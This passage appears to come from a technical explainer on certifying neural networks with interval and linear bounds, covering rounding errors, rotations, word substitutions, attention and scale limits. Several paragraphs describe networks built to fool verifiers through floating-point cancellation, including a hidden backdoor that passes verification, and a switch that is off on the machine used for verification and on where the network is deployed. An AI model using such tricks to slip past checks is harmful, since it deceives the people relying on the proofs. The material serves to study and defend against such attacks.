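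| Convolution software | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, standard library routine | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, most often with the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately. Jia and Rinard chose each image's brightness to bring its margin close to zero, so this is not the failure rate for ordinary images.

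Loose bounds gave some accidental protection. CROWN, the linear relaxation, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. IBP is also loose in the XOR network at (1, 0), where certification stops at ε = 1/12 while the true margin is still 2/3. At (0, 0) IBP is exact, so the true margin approaches zero as ε approaches the certified radius, and there is no such protection.

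An attacker who designs the network can also defeat verification that uses loose bounds. Jia and Rinard built a network with a hidden unit that, in exact arithmetic, never exceeds zero anywhere in the box. The unit's output is one class's score, and the other class's score is fixed at 10⁻⁷. CROWN proved the decision stable, but rounding raised the unit's output above 10⁻⁷ in all five versions of the software.

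In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network that makes the gap between what is proved and what the program computes much larger. One unit adds a huge number ω, then −ω, then 1. The network gets 1, but the solver inside MIPVerify may add the terms in another order, lose the 1 to rounding and get 0. The verifier then misses every input that belongs to the second class. Zombori and colleagues tried 500 random networks with 17 values of ω each, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰, and three solvers. The verifier wrongly reported a constant class every time.

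A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to notice, so Zombori and colleagues also spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers the average weight is only about 2.1. The attack still worked every time for the larger values of ω, and for 92% to 99% of the networks at 2⁵⁴. Such a unit can hide a backdoor. In their example, a digit classifier passes verification as before but misbehaves when the top left pixel, which is black in every MNIST image, is brighter than 0.05. Adding a very small random change to the weights stops this attack, probably because ω and −ω no longer cancel. If ω is 10¹⁷, a change of one part in a billion leaves a remainder of 10⁸. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to exist.

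A verifier that handles rounding correctly for one machine can still be wrong about another. A unit that adds 2⁵⁴, 1 and −2⁵⁴ outputs 0 or 1 depending on the order of addition, so an attacker could use it as a switch that is off on the machine used for verification and on where the network is deployed. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that common file formats for networks don't record enough detail to rule this out. A few studies therefore verify the network as a program, usually in C, which fixes the order of operations.

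Jia and Rinard argue that verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 does not reliably account for rounding, because nothing guarantees that the error is smaller than the gap between the two values. They suggest restricting the network to coarse values instead. For example, if the XOR inputs are multiples of 1/256, all the sums are too, and a 32-bit number holds them exactly, so the order of addition makes no difference.

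Rounding does not limit what interval analysis could prove in principle. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any robust classifier on floating-point inputs between −1 and 1, there is a floating-point network that gives identical answers and that interval analysis can prove robust. The bounds are exact, partly because a computer can represent only finitely many inputs, whereas the corresponding theorem for real numbers needs a small tolerance. The theorem assumes a fixed order of addition and does not show that training will find such a network.

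### Rotations, shifts and changed content

Most of the ways a photograph can vary involve more than small changes to each pixel. If an image with a sharp black-and-white edge shifts by one pixel, the pixels at the edge change by 1, the whole brightness range. A perturbation box needs ε = 1 to contain the shifted image, and a box that large contains every possible image.

The XOR network shows what goes wrong. Treat its inputs as two pixels, and let a bright spot slide from the first to the second:

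x₁ = 1 − δ, x₂ = δ, with δ between 0 and 1.

The sum is always 1, so the network classifies every image as "different" with a margin of 1. But each pixel on its own ranges from 0 to 1, so the smallest box around these images is the whole square, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which the network classifies as "same". Even a complete verifier must reject this box. If the verifier keeps both pixels as formulas in δ, the sum simplifies to 1 and the proof is immediate.

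For rotations, the pixel ranges are often too wide as well. A rotated pixel usually falls between several original pixels, and its brightness is a weighted average of theirs. If it lies between two white pixels, its value is (1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 1 = 1 for any δ from 0 to 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two δs as independent and returns [0, 2]. Rotation also affects pixels far from the centre most. In a 28 by 28 image, a point 14 pixels from the centre moves along an arc of almost 15 pixels as the angle goes from −30° to 30°, so it may take on nearly any brightness.

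*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) replaced these ranges with bounds that are linear in the angle. Its system, DeepG, computes these bounds for each pixel as follows.

1. Split the range of angles into parts. For one part, compute the pixel's value at a sample of angles.
2. Fit the line that lies as close as possible below the sampled values. In their example, this is 1.07 − 0.90φ for angles φ from 0 to π/4.
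3. Bound how far the pixel can fall below the line between the samples, here at most 0.08 plus a tolerance of 0.02.
4. Lower the line by that amount, to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which makes it a sound lower bound. Find an upper line in the same way.

DeepPoly then propagates the lines through the network. Because all pixels share the same φ, the analysis keeps much of the dependence between them. The next table compares DeepG with interval bounds on the pixels. Both methods used DeepPoly for the network and took about the same time. The percentages are of the correctly classified images in a random sample of 100.

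| Dataset and change | Broken by 100 random tries | Certified, interval pixels | Certified, DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shift up to 2 pixels each way | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), scaling up to 20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° and shear up to 2% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

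On CIFAR-10 rotations, the attack and DeepG together leave 1.4% of the images undecided, while interval bounds on the pixels leave about 61% undecided. The number of transformation parameters matters more than the size of the change, since interval bounds certified some rotations of 10° but no combinations of a 2° rotation with a slight shear. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, bounding each step of the transformation by lines certified 14% of the images, while DeepG, which bounds the whole transformation, certified 90% and intervals certified none.

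Training can partly make up for loose pixel bounds. For two-pixel shifts on MNIST, bounding each pixel with an interval certified none of the images when the network was trained on shifted images alone, and 42% when training also included sound bounds for pixel noise.

Some other changes are easier to describe. A fade from a sharp image to a blurred one moves every pixel along a straight line, so a single parameter describes it exactly. A sticker can change a few pixels completely, so the box must be wide in those pixels and have zero width in the rest. A 5 by 5 sticker has 576 possible positions in a 28 by 28 image, and each position needs its own box to check. But no range of parameters describes "any other object in the background" or "a different camera in winter", so someone has to specify what may change before a verifier can prove anything about it.

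Certificates at test points also leave most inputs uncovered. The true robust boxes around the four XOR inputs cover a quarter of the square between 0 and 1, and IBP's boxes cover only a twelfth. Similarly, even a certified accuracy of 90% on test images gives no proof about an image outside the boxes around them.

### A constant answer can be wrong

A certificate proves that small noise won't change the predicted class, whether or not that class is correct. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the verifier may well prove that the mistake is stable. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because the test images have known labels. Images the network classifies in use have no labels, so proving that a classification is stable gives no evidence that it is right.

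A large box can contain inputs with different correct answers, and a network that gives the same answer throughout such a box must be wrong somewhere in it. This happens if an alarm should sound above 40 degrees, the reading is 39.8, and the box extends half a degree either way. With images, a pen stroke of brightness 0.3 on a black background can vanish at ε = 0.3, and that stroke may be the only difference between two digits. At ε = 0.5, every box contains the uniformly grey image, so no network can be certified on two images with different labels. Rotation has a similar limit, since a 6 turned by 180° is a 9.

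Choosing ε thus requires a judgement about which inputs should have the same label. Interval analysis can't supply that judgement.

### Word substitutions and attention

Text has no natural ε. A language network turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and most points near an embedding don't correspond to any word. It is more meaningful to test whether the classification stays the same when someone replaces words with synonyms from a fixed list. If each of 20 words has four substitutes, there are 5²⁰ possible sentences, or about 95 trillion. Interval analysis can cover them all in one run by giving each position the smallest box that contains the embeddings of its allowed words.

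Suppose "good" has the embedding (0.8, 0.1), "fine" has (0.6, 0.3) and "great" has (1.0, 0.2). Their box is [0.6, 1.0] × [0.1, 0.3]. If the first layer subtracts the second number from the first, the box gives the range [0.3, 0.9]. The three words themselves give 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, so the exact range is [0.3, 0.8]. Because the list of words is finite, one can find this exact range by computing the first layer separately for every word and taking the smallest and largest results. Later layers still combine the ranges from different word positions as usual. Added or deleted words need separate checks, since they shift every word after them.

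Interval bounds can also be loose for attention in transformers, because attention weights always sum to 1 but interval arithmetic bounds each one separately. For two words with relevance scores in [−1, 1], each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both words have the value 10, their weighted average is 10, but interval arithmetic gives [2.4, 17.6].

Interval bounds on attention weights become looser as texts get longer, and even small noise can make them loose. Suppose queries and keys have 64 entries of size 1, each with a radius of 0.1. The product rule gives each of the 64 products a radius of up to 0.21. Their sum has a radius of 13.4, which transformers reduce to about 1.7 by dividing by √64. In a long text with equal central scores, the computed upper bound on a weight is then almost 29 times its central value. Linear relaxations preserve some of the links between quantities, but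 attention remains difficult for them, as the many unsettled vision-transformer instances in the 2026 competition suggest.

### How size limits the method

Interval analysis is fast enough to run on a very large model, but the result may be useless. Large networks usually have residual connections, which add a block's output to its input. If a block computes −x/2, the sum is x/2 and the interval's true radius halves. Interval arithmetic adds the two radii and gets 1.5 times the original. After 80 such blocks, the computed radius is about 10¹⁴ times the original, although the true radius is almost zero.

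Balunović and colleagues certified rotations of up to 2° on two residual CIFAR-10 networks and showed how much the results depend on the training and the bounds. The first network has 312,000 units, was trained against attacks and has an accuracy of 83.8%. DeepG certified 91.1% of the images, while interval bounds on the pixels certified 1.3%, and certification took 528 seconds per image. The second network has 558,000 units and was trained on sound bounds. DeepG certified 82.2% of the images and interval bounds 77.8%, but the network's accuracy was only 40.2%, and certification took 1,652 seconds per image.

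Certificates also exist for larger image networks, but they cover only a few chosen properties, as with VGG16, or the certified accuracy is very low, as with the IBP-trained ImageNet network. Randomized smoothing works on larger models, but its guarantee is statistical and applies to a smoothed classifier rather than the original network.

A language model that writes text also needs a more demanding specification than a classifier. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, chosen from tens of thousands. To prove that a 200-token reply stays the same for every allowed wording of the prompt, the interval check must succeed at all 200 steps. If it fails at one step, the model may choose a different token there, and the check must then cover more possible inputs at every later step. A certificate for a small sentence classifier, like those in the competition, is therefore little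 evidence that such a model could be certified.

### Narrower claims for larger systems

One response is to certify a smaller set of changes, such as rotations. A rotation has one parameter, its angle, so splitting the range of angles into 60 parts takes 60 checks. Splitting the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel digit image the same way would take 60^784 checks. A proof for rotations doesn't cover other changes, but rotations may be what an engineer cares about.

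One can also start the intervals at a hidden layer, so that they have fewer layers in which to widen. Around the hidden values (1, 0) in the XOR network, noise of up to ρ keeps the score of "different" at 1 − 3ρ or more, so every ρ below 1/6 is safe. This check covers all inputs whose sum lies strictly between 5/6 and 7/6, including inputs as far apart as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). In a large network, one could run a new input through the early layers and check whether its hidden values fall in a certified box, but such a box does not show how much noise in the original input is safe.

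A large system can contain a small network certified on its own. Zhou and colleagues suggest their method for networks with few inputs in power electronics and analogue-to-digital converters, and the ACAS Xu networks are another example. The certificate is useful only if the rest of the system supplies inputs inside the certified box. Suppose a large vision network estimates a distance to within 2 metres in 99.9% of cases, and a small controller is certified for errors of up to 2 metres. In at least 99.9% of cases, the controller then makes the same decision as it would with the exact distance, but the 99.9% figure comes from testing the vision network, not from a proof.
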